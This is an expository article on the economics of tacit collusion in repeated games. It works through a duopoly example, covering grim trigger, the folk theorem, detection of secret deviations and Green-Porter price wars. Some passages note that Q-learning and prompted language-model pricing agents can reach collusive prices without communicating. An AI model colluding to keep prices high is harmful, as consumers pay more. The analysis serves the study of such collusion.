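# Detecting deviations and sustaining tacit collusion among AI agents in repeated games

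## Tacit collusion as a repeated game

Tacit collusion occurs when competing firms keep their prices above the competitive level, or their output below it, without an agreement. Each firm holds back because it expects its rivals to notice a price cut and respond, so a brief rise in profit would be followed by a longer period of low profit. The same reasoning applies to fleets that share a fishing ground or users who share a computing cluster, where each could gain by taking more than its share. Economists analyse these situations with the theory of repeated games, which describes the outcomes self-interested players can sustain when they interact repeatedly and no court enforces their arrangements.

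### The game played once

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to every player for each combination of actions. A combination is a Nash equilibrium if no player could get a higher payoff by changing its own action while the others keep theirs.

A market with two firms, a duopoly, is enough to show the difficulty. The numbers come from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, who let pricing software compete in a simulated market. Two firms sell the same product, produce it at zero cost and choose their outputs at the same moment. The price is 300 minus their total output. (In the simulations 300 is only the average, and demand fluctuates around it. For now it stays put.)

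If its rival produces q, a firm that considers only the current period earns most by producing (300 − q)/2. Both firms are at their best reply simultaneously only when each produces 100, which gives a price of 100 and a profit of 10,000 each. This equilibrium is the competitive benchmark, although the price is still well above the zero cost of production.

The two firms could earn more by jointly producing the monopoly output of 150, which would sell at a price of 150. Each firm would then produce 75 and earn 11,250. But the best reply to an output of 75 is 112.5, and a firm that switches to it raises its own profit to 12,656.25 and lowers its rival's.

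| Outputs (A, B) | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75, 75 (collusion) | 150 | 11,250 | 11,250 |
| 112.5, 75 (A deviates) | 112.5 | 12,656.25 | 8,437.50 |
| 100, 100 (competition) | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The deviation gain G is the extra profit a firm earns in the period in which it deviates: 12,656.25 − 11,250 = 1,406.25. The punishment loss L is the profit it forgoes in each period of competition that follows: 11,250 − 10,000 = 1,250. When the firms meet only once, a firm that deviates gains G and never incurs L, so collusion fails. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's private incentive leaves both worse off than if they had colluded.

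### The game repeated

Now the same two firms play the same game in every period, with no known last period. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much they care about the future. A profit of 1 in the next period is worth δ today, a profit of 1 in the period after that is worth δ², and so on. A constant profit π from today onwards is therefore worth π/(1 − δ). A low δ may reflect a high interest rate, long gaps between periods, or a high chance that the market disappears.

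A known last round can undermine cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, both players defect in the last round because nobody can punish them afterward. Since they will defect then whatever happens, they also have no way to punish defection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note this result but add that anecdotes and experiments suggest players cooperate when the number of rounds is large. They also prove that a small probability that some player is "irrational" in the right way can restore cooperation.

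The simplest punishment is the one that Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, introduced, and game theorists now call it grim trigger. Each firm produces 75 as long as both have always produced 75. After any other output, both produce 100 for ever. Suppose that each firm sees the other's output exactly, one period later. A firm that conforms can look forward to

11,250/(1 − δ),

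while a firm that deviates in the best possible way gets

12,656.25 + 10,000 × δ/(1 − δ).

Conforming is at least as good when the one-off gain does not exceed the discounted stream of losses, that is, when G ≤ L × δ/(1 − δ). Rearranged, the condition is

δ ≥ G/(G + L) = 1,406.25/2,656.25 ≈ 0.529.

The threat is also credible, because once both firms have switched to 100, each is playing its best reply to the other and loses nothing by carrying out the punishment. Such a pair of strategies is subgame-perfect, meaning that it is an equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that would not occur if both firms followed it.

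The threshold of 0.529 applies only to this market and this punishment. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a lecture chapter on implicit cartels, shows that, in general, the threshold rises towards 1 as firms are added. In this market it is 0.571 for three firms and 0.752 for ten, because each firm's share of the collusive profit shrinks while the temptation to expand output remains. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of markets populated by different language models, reports that laboratory experiments also suggest collusion is harder to sustain with more firms. Two firms that are too impatient to hold output at 75 each can still keep it below 100. At δ = 0.3, they can each produce about 86 and earn close to 11,000.

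Permanent reversion to competition is convenient to calculate with, but it is a fairly mild punishment, and a harsher one sustains collusion at a lower discount factor. In the "carrot and stick" strategy of the same MIT chapter, both firms respond to a deviation by producing 300 each for one period, then return to 75. The price during that period is zero, and neither firm can raise it by cutting output alone. A firm that refuses to take part only prolongs the punishment. Deviating gains a firm 1,406.25 now but loses it 11,250 in the next period, so the strategy deters deviation when δ × 11,250 is at least 1,406.25, which means δ must be at least 0.125.

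The folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes in equilibrium. Each player has a profit floor, the lowest profit its rivals can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the duopoly this floor is zero, because a firm cannot earn a profit if its rival produces 300. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that in a two-player game, any feasible pair of average payoffs above the players' floors can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1. With more players, they need an extra condition that allows the players to reward whoever carries out a punishment. In the duopoly, average profits of 11,250 each qualify, but so do 20,000 for one firm and 2,000 for the other, or 5,000 each, which is less than the firms would earn by competing. The theorem therefore establishes that patient rivals can collude, but it gives no reason to expect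 that they will, and it does not explain how rivals who never communicate would settle on one of so many equilibria.

### Secret price cuts

In practice, firms are usually patient enough to sustain tacit collusion. A firm that changes its prices weekly and discounts profits at 10 per cent a year has a weekly δ of about 0.998, far above any threshold in the last few paragraphs. If impatience were the only obstacle, tacit collusion should be nearly universal among small groups of rivals. The model's weak point is its assumption that each firm sees what the other did.

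*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) made detecting cheating central to the study of collusion. A cartel member that can secretly break the agreement earns more than it would by keeping it, so every cartel has to police its members, which basically means detecting significant departures from the collusive price. Once rivals discover a price cut, they match it, and the advantage disappears. Stigler argued that where rivals discover cuts slowly or incompletely, the cartel has to keep prices close to the competitive level so that the temptation to cheat stays small. In the duopoly, the equivalent of a secret price cut is a secret increase in output.

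Apart from the number of firms, the chance of detecting price cuts depends on how many customers are offered them. If a rival has a 1 in 100 chance of hearing about any one cut, a seller who offers cuts to 100 customers has a 63 per cent chance of being discovered, and a seller who offers them to 1,000 is almost certain to be. Stigler concluded that sellers would often collude against small buyers while undercutting one another for large ones. He expected collusion to work best against governments that open sealed bids in public, because the whole industry then learns every price. He expected it to work badly in construction, where customers keep changing and a lost sale is little evidence that a rival cut its price.

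Sellers usually have to infer secret price cuts from the loss of customers, who may also leave for other reasons. The *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the seller to a gambler who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50, loses 20, and must decide whether the die is loaded or the losses are bad luck. In one of Stigler's examples, with ten sellers and 100 buyers, 90 per cent of whom normally stay with their supplier, a secret price-cutter could raise its sales by about half, taking a little from each rival, before any single rival had grounds for suspicion. If the nine rivals pooled their information, that gain would fall to 29 per cent.

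Stigler's argument has lasted because it identified the right variable, the quality of firms' information, but his evidence was weaker than his reasoning. Among eight classes of steel product sold in 1939, discounts from the list price were largest where transaction prices varied most. He took this as a sign that poor information encourages price-cutting. But secret discounts would themselves make prices vary, so the correlation cannot show which caused which, and he conceded that his findings "do not constitute strong support".

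### Who detects what

The word "detection" has two uses in this literature. It can mean a firm detecting that its rival has deviated from collusion, which keeps collusion going, or a competition authority detecting that the firms are colluding, which threatens to end it. When theorists of repeated games call a deviation detectable, they mean detectable by the other players.

Perfect observation can help firms sustain collusion while making it harder for outsiders to detect. In the duopoly, a firm that produced 75 and sees a price of 112.5 can calculate that its rival produced 112.5. The rival knows it would be caught and punished, so it never deviates. The price stays at 150, no punishment takes place, and an outsider who doesn't know the demand and cost figures sees only a stable price. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, objected that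 the punishment in Friedman's model deters deviation so well that nobody observes it, which makes market data a poor guide to whether firms are colluding or competing. In their own model, observation is imperfect and price wars occur.

Effective policing within a cartel can also leave evidence for investigators. Stigler thought that fixing market shares and inspecting each member's output was probably the most efficient way to stop secret price-cutting. Such schemes may require payments between firms, and they leave traces in output records. Harrington (2002) modelled firms that fix prices but worry about raising suspicion. Antitrust law then has complicated effects on the price, because it interacts with the conditions that keep the cartel stable from within. According to the summary in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), a fixed fine alone does not change the long-run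 cartel price in Harrington's model, but a higher probability of detection by the authority lowers it.

Antitrust policy typically targets explicit agreements, so an authority may have no case against tacit collusion even when it is quite sure that prices are too high. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, give this as a reason to take pricing software seriously, because programs that reach high prices without communicating would fall outside the usual rules. They also insist that high prices alone are not collusion, since economists use the term only when a scheme of reward and punishment makes the high price worth keeping. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) holds pricing software to the same standard and adds that the threat of punishment must be credible, meaning that carrying it out is the best course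 under the scheme.

### Two kinds of artificial player

Most experiments on collusion between machines use one of two kinds of agent. The older is Q-learning, an algorithm Watkins proposed in 1989 for problems with a single decision-maker. It learns by trial and reward, using a table with a row for each situation it can distinguish, such as last period's outputs, and a column for each possible action. Each cell contains the estimated discounted profit from taking that action in that situation. In the simulated duopoly, each firm has 15 possible outputs, so a program that stores both firms' last choices needs a table with 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

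After each period the program revises only the cell it has just used. It blends the old estimate with a new one, equal to the profit just earned plus δ times the highest estimate in the row for the situation it has now reached. Calvano and colleagues give the new estimate a weight of 15 per cent and set δ at 0.95, well above the 0.529 that grim trigger requires. Early on, the program learns mostly from outputs it picks at random. It gradually shifts towards the action with the highest estimate, but with these settings it still chooses at random half the time after about 173,000 periods. The program has no built-in information that a rival exists. Since the rival is usually another program that is changing its own behaviour, there is no general guarantee that the two will settle down, or that they will reach an equilibrium if they do.

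A learner this slow is an idealisation of commercial software, but self-learning products are on the market. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a survey by Calzolari and Hanspach in which 27 per cent of suppliers of repricing tools described their algorithms as self-learning.

The newer kind of agent is a prompted language model, a neural network already trained on a large body of text to produce more text. An experimenter writes a prompt that describes the market, lists recent prices and profits, and instructs the model to earn as much as it can. The model replies with a price, often together with a plan and some notes, and the surrounding software copies these into the next prompt as memory. Such an agent can set a price without first going through a long period of trial and error in the market. How heavily it weighs the future depends on its training and the wording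 of the prompt, and it need not contain any number that corresponds to δ.

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. For the Q-learner, the policy is the finished table, and for the language model, it is the network together with its prompt and notes. A rival firm usually cannot see any of these, so it has to judge the agent by its prices and outputs, or by indirect evidence of them.

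## What makes a deviation detectable

Rivals can respond to a deviation only if it changes something they observe. Game theorists describe what players observe with a monitoring structure, which gives the probability p(y|a) that players receive the signals y when they take the actions a (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023, *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*). Monitoring is perfect if players observe the actions themselves, public if they all receive the same noisy signal, and private if each receives its own noisy signal.

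In the duopoly with fixed demand, the price reveals the rival's output, so monitoring is effectively perfect. If demand fluctuates, a price of 112.5 may mean that the rival produced 112.5 units or that demand was weak. The monitoring structure then consists of two overlapping price distributions, one centred on 150 when both firms conform and the other on 112.5 when one deviates. A simpler description, in which each period ends with either a good or a bad signal, is often enough. The detection rate d is the probability of a bad signal when someone deviates, and the false-alarm rate f is the probability of one when nobody does.

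A deviation is detectable if it changes the probability distribution of what the other players observe. If the price falls below some level in 10 per cent of periods when both firms conform and in 11 per cent when one of them cheats, the cheating is detectable, even though a single low price is only weak evidence of it. Detectability also depends on the monitoring structure, so the same price cut may be detectable where sellers post their prices but not where they negotiate in private.

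### Actions that leave the same trace

Ehud Lehrer developed much of the theory of undetectable deviations in papers from 1989 to 1992, starting with *Lower equilibrium payoffs in two-player repeated games with non-observable actions* (1989). *Two-Player Repeated Games with Nonobservable Actions and Observable Payoffs* covers a setting where each player learns its own payoff after every round and perhaps nothing else, much like a firm that sees its own profits but not its rival's accounts.

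*Repeated Games with Partial Monitoring* (Hillas and Liu, 1995) explains Lehrer's definition of indistinguishable actions and extends it to random signals. Two actions by one player are indistinguishable if they produce the same signal for a second player, whatever the second player does. If the signals differ under even one of the second player's actions, the second player can take that action from time to time as a check.

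A deviation may be detected even if the action is indistinguishable from the prescribed one. Suppose a firm is supposed to monitor its rival's prices but stops, while keeping its own prices the same. The rival can change its price and see whether the firm responds as expected, which the firm cannot do reliably if it has not seen the change. Lehrer therefore counted a deviation as undetectable only if it is indistinguishable from the prescribed action and leaves the deviator at least as well informed as that action would.

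Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, builds a contract on a similar idea. Ann owns a restaurant and wants Bob to check the till against the bills each night. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count. So on some nights she secretly takes money out, and she pays him only if he reports a mismatch on those nights and no mismatch on the others. Bob cannot know which report will earn his wage unless he counts. Airport authorities similarly superimpose images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens.

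Lehrer's *Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Repeated Games with Nonobservable Actions* characterises what such monitoring can sustain when players care only about their long-run average payoffs. As Hillas and Liu restate the result, the players can reach any pair of payoffs above their floors that comes from a pattern of play in which neither gains from an undetectable deviation. They may need private random hints about what to play, and each must be able to affect what the other sees. The time it takes for statistical evidence to build up does not matter to these players, because they do not discount future payoffs, but it matters a great deal to firms that do.

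### Why only profitable, undetectable deviations matter

The central result is easiest to see with an outside party who can pay or fine a player according to the signal, in any amount. Let a be the action the player should take, and let the other players do their part. Write g(b) for the extra profit the player would earn from some other action b, before any payment, and w(s) for the payment after signal s, with a fine counting as a negative payment. The player has no reason to switch from a to b if

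g(b) ≤ the sum over all signals s of w(s) × [p(s|a) − p(s|b)].

The right-hand side is the amount the player would lose in expected payments by switching. By the theorem, payments that satisfy this condition for every b exist if and only if no deviation, pure or mixed, is both profitable and undetectable. In a mixed deviation, the player chooses among several actions at random.

One half of the proof is immediate. An undetectable deviation produces every signal with the same probability as *a* does, so the player expects the same payment either way. If the deviation is also profitable, the player keeps the whole gain whatever the payments are.

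For the other half, suppose that no payments work. The conditions form a finite list of linear inequalities, one for each b, in the unknown payments w(s). Because the list has no solution, Farkas's lemma guarantees that there are non-negative multipliers λ(b) with the following property. If we multiply each inequality by its λ(b) and add the results, the unknowns cancel and a false statement remains. That statement must be that the sum of λ(b) × g(b) is at most zero, when in fact it is positive.

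Dividing the multipliers by their total makes them add up to one, so they can be treated as the probabilities of a mixed deviation. Because the payments cancelled, this mixture must produce each signal exactly as often as a does, which makes it undetectable. Its average gain is positive, so it is also profitable. Suitable payments therefore exist whenever no deviation is both profitable and undetectable.

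*Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) uses the same duality argument for an employer who pays by results. The employer can induce an action unless some mixture of other actions gives the same distribution of results at a lower average cost to the worker. Rahman reaches the theorem through an imagined contest between a principal, who chooses payments, and an opponent, who chooses deviations. A detectable deviation makes some signals more likely and others less likely. The principal can therefore deter it by fining the player after the signals it makes more likely and paying the player after those it makes less likely, as long as the gap between the fine and the payment is wide enough. Payments that deter one deviation might encourage another, but Rahman shows that if the principal can deter every deviation separately, including mixed ones, a single scheme deters them all.

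One of his examples shows why the mixed deviations are essential. Bob has three actions. L always produces a good signal, M always produces a bad one, and R produces each half the time. Suppose Bob is meant to choose R but would earn 1 more from L or M, and that he is also paid x after a good signal and y after a bad one. L then brings him x + 1 and M brings him y + 1, while R brings him only the average of x and y. The larger of x and y is at least their average, so either L or M always pays more than R. Anyone could tell L or M from R after a few rounds, but tossing a coin between L and M produces good and bad signals with the same probabilities as R.

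Rahman's remedy is to make the monitoring unpredictable. If a second worker switches to another action, R produces a good signal only a third of the time, so Bob would now have to choose L a third of the time to imitate R. If Bob's payment depends on the second worker's action and he does not know which action that is, no single mixture will imitate R in both cases, and the deviation becomes detectable.

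According to *Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games* (2023), the standard condition is that undetectable deviations must be unprofitable. Unprofitable deviations need not be detectable. *Designing Efficient Resource Sharing For Impatient Players Using Limited Monitoring* (2013) considers users of a shared resource and a signal with only two values. It assumes that every profitable deviation makes the bad signal more likely, but allows unprofitable ones to go unnoticed.

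A deviator may also be able to disguise what it does. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) considers pass-or-fail audits of infrastructure providers. It defines the detection gap as a deviating provider's failure rate minus a compliant provider's, assuming the deviator manipulates the signals as well as it can. If a cost-saving deviation leaves no positive gap, no scheme based on the audit results can deter it. The detection rates in the rest of this section should likewise be read as rates against the deviator's best disguise.

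### When punishments have a limit

Rivals in a market have no outside party to pay or fine them, so they reward and punish one another through future profits. Those profits are limited, and a punishment aimed at one firm usually hurts the others. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, nevertheless prove a folk theorem for players who see only a noisy public signal. Their central condition is that the signal must allow players to detect deviations and to tell one player's deviations from another's.

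Limits on punishment turn a yes-or-no question into one of degree. With unlimited fines, a deviation that raises the probability of a bad signal by one in a million is as easy to deter as any other, because the fine can be enormous. Rahman shows that when payments must stay within fixed bounds, the gain from each deviation can be no larger than the bound times the total change in the signal probabilities. With a good signal and a bad one, the condition becomes

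gain ≤ (difference between the best and worst payments) × (d − f).

A weak signal therefore needs a severe punishment, and where punishment can go no further, the signal has to improve.

### How often a record has to catch a deviation

In the duopoly, the future profits at stake are easy to calculate. Suppose that each deviation produces a bad signal with probability d, that conforming never does, and that both firms see the signal before the next period. The firms play grim trigger, and a bad signal now sets it off. A firm that deviates gains G = 1,406.25 at once. With probability 1 − d, nothing follows. With probability d, it loses L = 1,250 in every later period, a stream worth δL/(1 − δ) today. Conforming is at least as good if

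G ≤ d × δL/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ G/(G + dL).

A firm that plans to keep deviating faces the same comparison each period until a bad signal appears, so this threshold also applies to longer deviations. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula for two price-setting sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*.

| Detection rate d | Lowest δ that sustains 75 each | Average periods until discovery |
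|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.529 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.692 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.918 | 10 |
| 0.0625 | 0.947 | 16 |

Patient firms need little monitoring. At δ = 0.95, permanent competition costs a firm 23,750 in present value, about 17 times what it gains by deviating, so a detection rate of about 0.06 is enough to deter deviation. An exact log of one randomly chosen period in 16 would meet that rate, but one in 17 would fall just short. For a firm that sets its output weekly and has δ = 0.998, logging about one week in 440 would be enough.

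The logged periods have to be chosen at random for this to work. If the firms know that the log covers every sixteenth period, they can deviate in the other fifteen and conform in the one that is logged. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) study random monitoring in large communities, with each player facing the same chance of a check in every period. They find that it can support cooperation if the players are patient enough relative to how much information the checks provide.

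Harsher punishments reduce the required detection rate further. If both firms respond to a bad signal by producing 300 each forever, which holds the price at zero, each loses 11,250 in profit per period instead of 1,250. At δ = 0.95, a detection rate of 0.0066, or one period in 152, is then sufficient. No punishment can sustain profits of 11,250 each in every period with a lower detection rate, because no punishment can push a firm's profit below zero.

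These figures rest on some generous assumptions. The first is that there are no false alarms, so the firms never carry out the punishment while both conform, and its severity does not reduce their profits. When demand is noisy, a run of bad luck can start a price war. The calculation also assumes that a detected deviation becomes common knowledge, meaning that both firms see the bad signal, each knows that the other has seen it, and so on, which lets them switch to 100 in the same period. If each firm keeps a separate record, one may begin to punish while the other sees no reason for it. Finally, the calculation assumes that d is the same in every period, whatever the size of the deviation. This is plausible for an exact log of randomly chosen periods, but much less plausible for a noisy price.

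### How late a record can arrive

A complete record can also fail to deter if it arrives too late. Suppose that every deviation comes to light, but only after k periods. Until then the rival continues to produce 75, so the deviator does best to go on producing 112.5 and collect G in each of the k periods. Permanent competition follows. Conforming is at least as good if the discounted gains do not exceed the discounted losses:

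G × (1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) ≤ L × δᵏ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δᵏ gives

δᵏ ≥ G/(G + L) ≈ 0.529.

With k = 1, this is the grim-trigger threshold for perfect monitoring. At δ = 0.95, the firms can tolerate a delay of at most 12 periods, since 0.95¹² is about 0.540 and 0.95¹³ about 0.513. At a weekly δ of 0.998 they could wait about six years, but the formula assumes that the rival, demand and strategies stay the same, and few firms could count on that for so long.

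A log that records one random period in sixteen deters deviation, even though it takes 16 periods on average to expose a persistent deviator, whereas a complete record that always arrives 13 periods late does not. Deterrence requires the average of δ raised to the power of the waiting time to reach 0.529, and this average gives more weight to early discoveries than to late ones. The random log can expose a deviator in the next period, while the fixed delay always allows 13 periods of undisturbed profit.

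Sampling and delay add up. Suppose that the log covers one random period in four and that δ is again 0.95. If the firms see each entry before the next period, the average is about 0.83, well above the 0.529 they need. They could delay every entry by up to eight periods and still sustain collusion, but a ninth would bring the average below 0.529.

### Hard cases

Whether rivals can detect a secret discount depends on which customers take it. Suppose that each seller sees only its own sales and everyone's list prices. A discount that draws buyers away from rivals is detectable because it lowers the rivals' average sales, even if each rival loses too few buyers to be sure of the reason. A discount that goes only to buyers who would have stayed anyway changes nothing that rivals see, but it also earns the seller nothing, so it doesn't need to be deterred. A discount that attracts buyers who would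 otherwise have bought from nobody threatens collusion, because it raises the seller's profit without changing rivals' sales or any list price. No punishment based on those signals can deter it.

Now suppose the price cut is smaller than the noise. Fluctuations in demand move the price with a standard deviation of 20, and one firm produces 76 instead of 75. The average price falls from 150 to 149, and the firm earns an extra 74 per period. The deviation is detectable because it shifts the distribution of prices, but it would take about 1,600 periods for the fall in the average price to reach twice its standard error. At δ = 0.95, a punishment that far away has almost no deterrent effect today. To deter the deviation, the firms would have to act much sooner, on much weaker evidence.

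Sugaya and Wolitzky, in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, make this tension precise. They measure detectability by the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared proportional change that a deviation makes to the probabilities of the signals. If a bad signal goes from 10 to 20 per cent, the divergence is 0.11; if it goes from 50 to 60 per cent, it is only 0.04, because the same ten-point rise stands out less against a common event. They then prove that in any equilibrium

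deviation gain ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

The variance is that of the player's own profit as actions change over the course of play. It enters because a noisy signal can provide an incentive only if profits go up and down with it. (The bound does not cover a bad signal that appears only after a deviation, as in the threshold formula above.)

By this measure, the small deviation is harder to deter. If play stays close to 75 each and δ is 0.95, the bound requires profits to have a standard deviation of roughly 340 to deter one extra unit of output, but only about 56 to deter the jump to 112.5. The large deviation earns 19 times as much, but it is much easier to detect. An exact log of randomly chosen periods reveals an output of 76 as reliably as one of 112.5, so under such a log the smaller deviation is easier to deter because it gains less.

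When a learning algorithm explores at random, it is no longer obvious what counts as conforming. Suppose the firms accept that a program will choose at random among its 15 possible outputs in 10 per cent of periods. Any particular high output then appears by chance in about 0.7 per cent of periods. A program that deliberately chooses it in 5 per cent of periods changes the distribution, so its deviation is detectable. But a single high output is weak evidence, and a rival that punished every one would also punish permitted exploration. To escape detection, the program would have to reproduce the whole pattern, including the random low outputs that lose it money. It could then gain only through timing. For example, if rivals see outputs but not demand, it could save its high outputs for periods when it has private information that demand is strong.

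Finally, an agent's policy may change before its actions do. Suppose a firm installs a new policy that will undercut its rival in three months but sets the same prices as the old one until then. No deviation has occurred yet, because a deviation is an action. The signals the rival receives are the same as before, and the firm has gained nothing. When the firm undercuts, the formulas for detection and delay apply as usual.

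A change is harder to detect if the new policy differs from the old one only in that it never punishes. While the rival conforms, both policies produce identical outputs, so no amount of ordinary market data can distinguish them. The rival could find out by producing 112.5 once and watching the response. With perfect monitoring and δ = 0.95, a rival that finds no punishment can keep deviating for ever, for a total gain of 28,125. If the punishment is still in place, the test costs the rival 22,344 and ends the collusion. The test is worthwhile only if the rival thinks there is more than about a 44 per cent chance that the threat has gone.

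## Noisy signals that everyone sees

The detection thresholds above were calculated assuming no false alarms. But a market price can cause false alarms, because weak demand can lower it as much as a rival's extra output does.

### Price wars without cheating

In Green and Porter's model, firms sell identical products and choose their outputs without seeing one another's. They all see the market price, which depends on their total output and on a random demand shock that none of them observes. The firms settle on a trigger price, and each produces its share of a restricted total while the market price stays at or above it. When the price drops below the trigger, they all switch to competitive output for a fixed number of periods, regardless of the price during that time, and then return to their restricted outputs.

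A firm that produces more than its share earns more today but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium, the profit on a little extra output equals the added risk of a war times the cost of a war, so no firm cheats. Each firm also knows its rivals' costs well enough to work out that they haven't cheated either. When the price is low, the firms therefore know that weak demand caused it, but they start the price war anyway.

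This looks irrational, and Green and Porter ask why the firms don't overlook the low price. Suppose the duopolists agreed to do so whenever each was confident that the other hadn't cheated. In equilibrium each is always confident of this, so they would overlook every low price. Extra output would then never start a price war, so each firm would do better to produce 112.5, and neither could still be confident that the other hadn't cheated. To deter extra output, a low price has to start a war whatever the firms believe caused it. Once the war has begun, neither firm gains by cutting its output alone, just as under grim trigger.

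Green and Porter's model changed how economists read price wars by showing that recurrent price collapses can be part of a stable collusive scheme. Economists had traditionally taken a sudden collapse as a sign that a cartel had failed, and some people concluded that such industries needed no intervention. Green and Porter give the example of a trade association that circulates prices weekly. If the price falls below the trigger in 2.5 per cent of normal weeks and a price war lasts ten weeks, the industry has about one war a year.

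Green and Porter's model is narrow in that firms can choose only their output, so rivals who suspected one firm would have no way to punish only that firm. Green and Porter also wrote that firms could logically reach such an arrangement tacitly, but that the scheme was complex enough to make explicit agreement seem the natural assumption.

### What false alarms cost

The duopoly shows how much profit the wars use up. Suppose again that each period ends with a good or a bad signal, which both firms see, and that the firms always treat each other alike. Let X be the future profit, valued today, that a firm loses when the signal is bad rather than good. As with limited payments, deterrence requires

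(d − f) × X ≥ G.

Now let V be a firm's total discounted profit under the best such scheme. It earns 11,250 this period. After a good signal it can look forward to V again at best, which is worth δV today, and with probability f a false alarm costs it X:

V = 11,250 + δV − fX.

Average profit per period is (1 − δ)V, which equals 11,250 − fX. The firms want X to be as small as deterrence allows, namely G/(d − f), and this gives

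best sustainable profit = collusive profit − G × f/(d − f).

The discount factor has dropped out of the formula. Firms must be patient enough for a loss of X to be possible, but more patience than that does not help. It allows shorter wars, but each war must still cost at least G/(d − f), and false alarms still occur at rate f.

The loss can also be written as G/(d/f − 1), so it depends on the signal only through the likelihood ratio d/f, which is how many times as likely a bad signal is when someone cheats as when no one does. Collusion at 75 each beats competition only if the loss is smaller than L, so d/f must exceed 1 + G/L = 2.125.

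| False-alarm rate f | Detection rate d | d/f | Loss per period | Best average profit | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 | 156 | 11,094 | 0.741 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | 156 | 11,094 | 0.935 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.25 | 1,125 | 10,125 | 0.957 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2,812 | worse than competing | none |

The last column assumes that the harshest punishment is permanent competition. A signal that catches nine deviations in ten is nearly worthless to the firms if it also goes off in four out of ten periods when no firm deviates, but the firms lose little with a signal that catches only one deviation in ten, provided that false alarms are rare and the firms are patient.

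Punishing too hard also lowers profit. With f = 0.05, d = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, a three-period war is slightly too short to deter cheating. A four-period war is long enough and gives an average profit of 11,063, close to the best possible. If the firms responded to the first bad signal by competing for ever, cheating would be just as unattractive, but average profit would fall to 10,641.

### Why firms might settle for less

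When the signal is too poor to support full collusion, the firms can still collude partially by cutting output less. If each produces 100 − e, it earns 100e − 2e² more than under competition, and its best deviation would gain it a further 2.25e². When e is small, e² is much smaller still, so a small cut in output raises profit by far more than it raises the gain from deviating. With d/f at 1.5, where outputs of 75 cannot be sustained, the best output is about 92 each, which gives an average profit of 10,385.

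Even with a good signal, firms gain by producing slightly more than the joint monopoly output, because a small increase hardly changes total profit but noticeably reduces the temptation to cheat. With d/f at 10, the firms do best producing about 78 each and earn 11,111. Green and Porter report the same result for their own model, where firms that choose the trigger and the length of price wars optimally give up some profit in normal periods to make the wars rarer or shorter.

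These figures again assume that d is the same for small and large deviations, which is unrealistic when the price is noisy. Suppose instead that demand shocks to the price are normally distributed, again with a standard deviation of 20. The firms produce 75 each and set the trigger price at 117, so a false alarm occurs in 5 per cent of periods. A firm that raises its output to 112.5 increases the chance of a war to 59 per cent, and a war that costs it 2,600 would deter it. But producing one extra unit adds 74 to the firm's profit and raises the chance of a war by only about half a percentage point. To deter such small increases, the war has to cost about 14,500.

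At δ = 0.95, even a permanent war costs only about 12,200, so the firms cannot sustain 75 each with this trigger. They can sustain 82 each with a trigger of 103 and wars lasting 41 periods, earning about 10,630 on average. Mild restraint is therefore still possible, but the wars are far longer than in the two-signal calculation.

With a bell curve, greater patience can also reduce the loss. Very low prices are stronger evidence of cheating than moderately low ones, so patient firms can lower the trigger and make price wars rarer but harsher. Cutting false alarms from one period in 20 to one in 1,000 reduces the loss at 75 each from 727 to 445, although δ must then be at least 0.998. Still more patient firms could lower the trigger further and shrink the loss towards zero. This works because the likelihood ratio keeps rising as prices fall in the lower tail of a bell curve. With distributions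 where the ratio is bounded, extra patience can reduce the loss only up to a point.

### The best possible scheme

Green and Porter fixed the form of the arrangement in advance, with one trigger, one length of price war, and competitive output during the war. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal Cartel Equilibria with Imperfect Monitoring*, looked for the best symmetric arrangement. Because a strategy can depend on the entire history of prices, there are far too many strategies to compare directly.

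Their solution was to summarise everything that happens after today in one number, the continuation value, which is the average profit a firm can expect from tomorrow onwards. A strategy then reduces to an output for today and a rule that assigns a continuation value to each possible signal. High values act as rewards and low ones as punishments. Unlike payments from an outsider, each promised value must be one that some equilibrium delivers, or the firms will not believe the promise.

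The restriction sounds circular, but repetition resolves it. Take f = 0.05, d = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, and suppose for the moment that a good signal could be followed by the full 11,250 per period. After allowing for the false-alarm loss of 156 in the first period, the best value today is

0.05 × (11,250 − 156) + 0.95 × 11,250 ≈ 11,242.

So 11,250 was too high. Starting again from 11,242 gives 11,235, and each further round closes 5 per cent of the remaining gap until the figure settles at 11,094, the only value that the calculation returns unchanged. In this simple case, the formula gives the same answer directly. In general, the method starts with a set certain to contain every equilibrium value and repeatedly discards values that no combination of output and believable promises can support. The remaining values are the equilibrium values. The method also works for games with many signals and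 no convenient formula.

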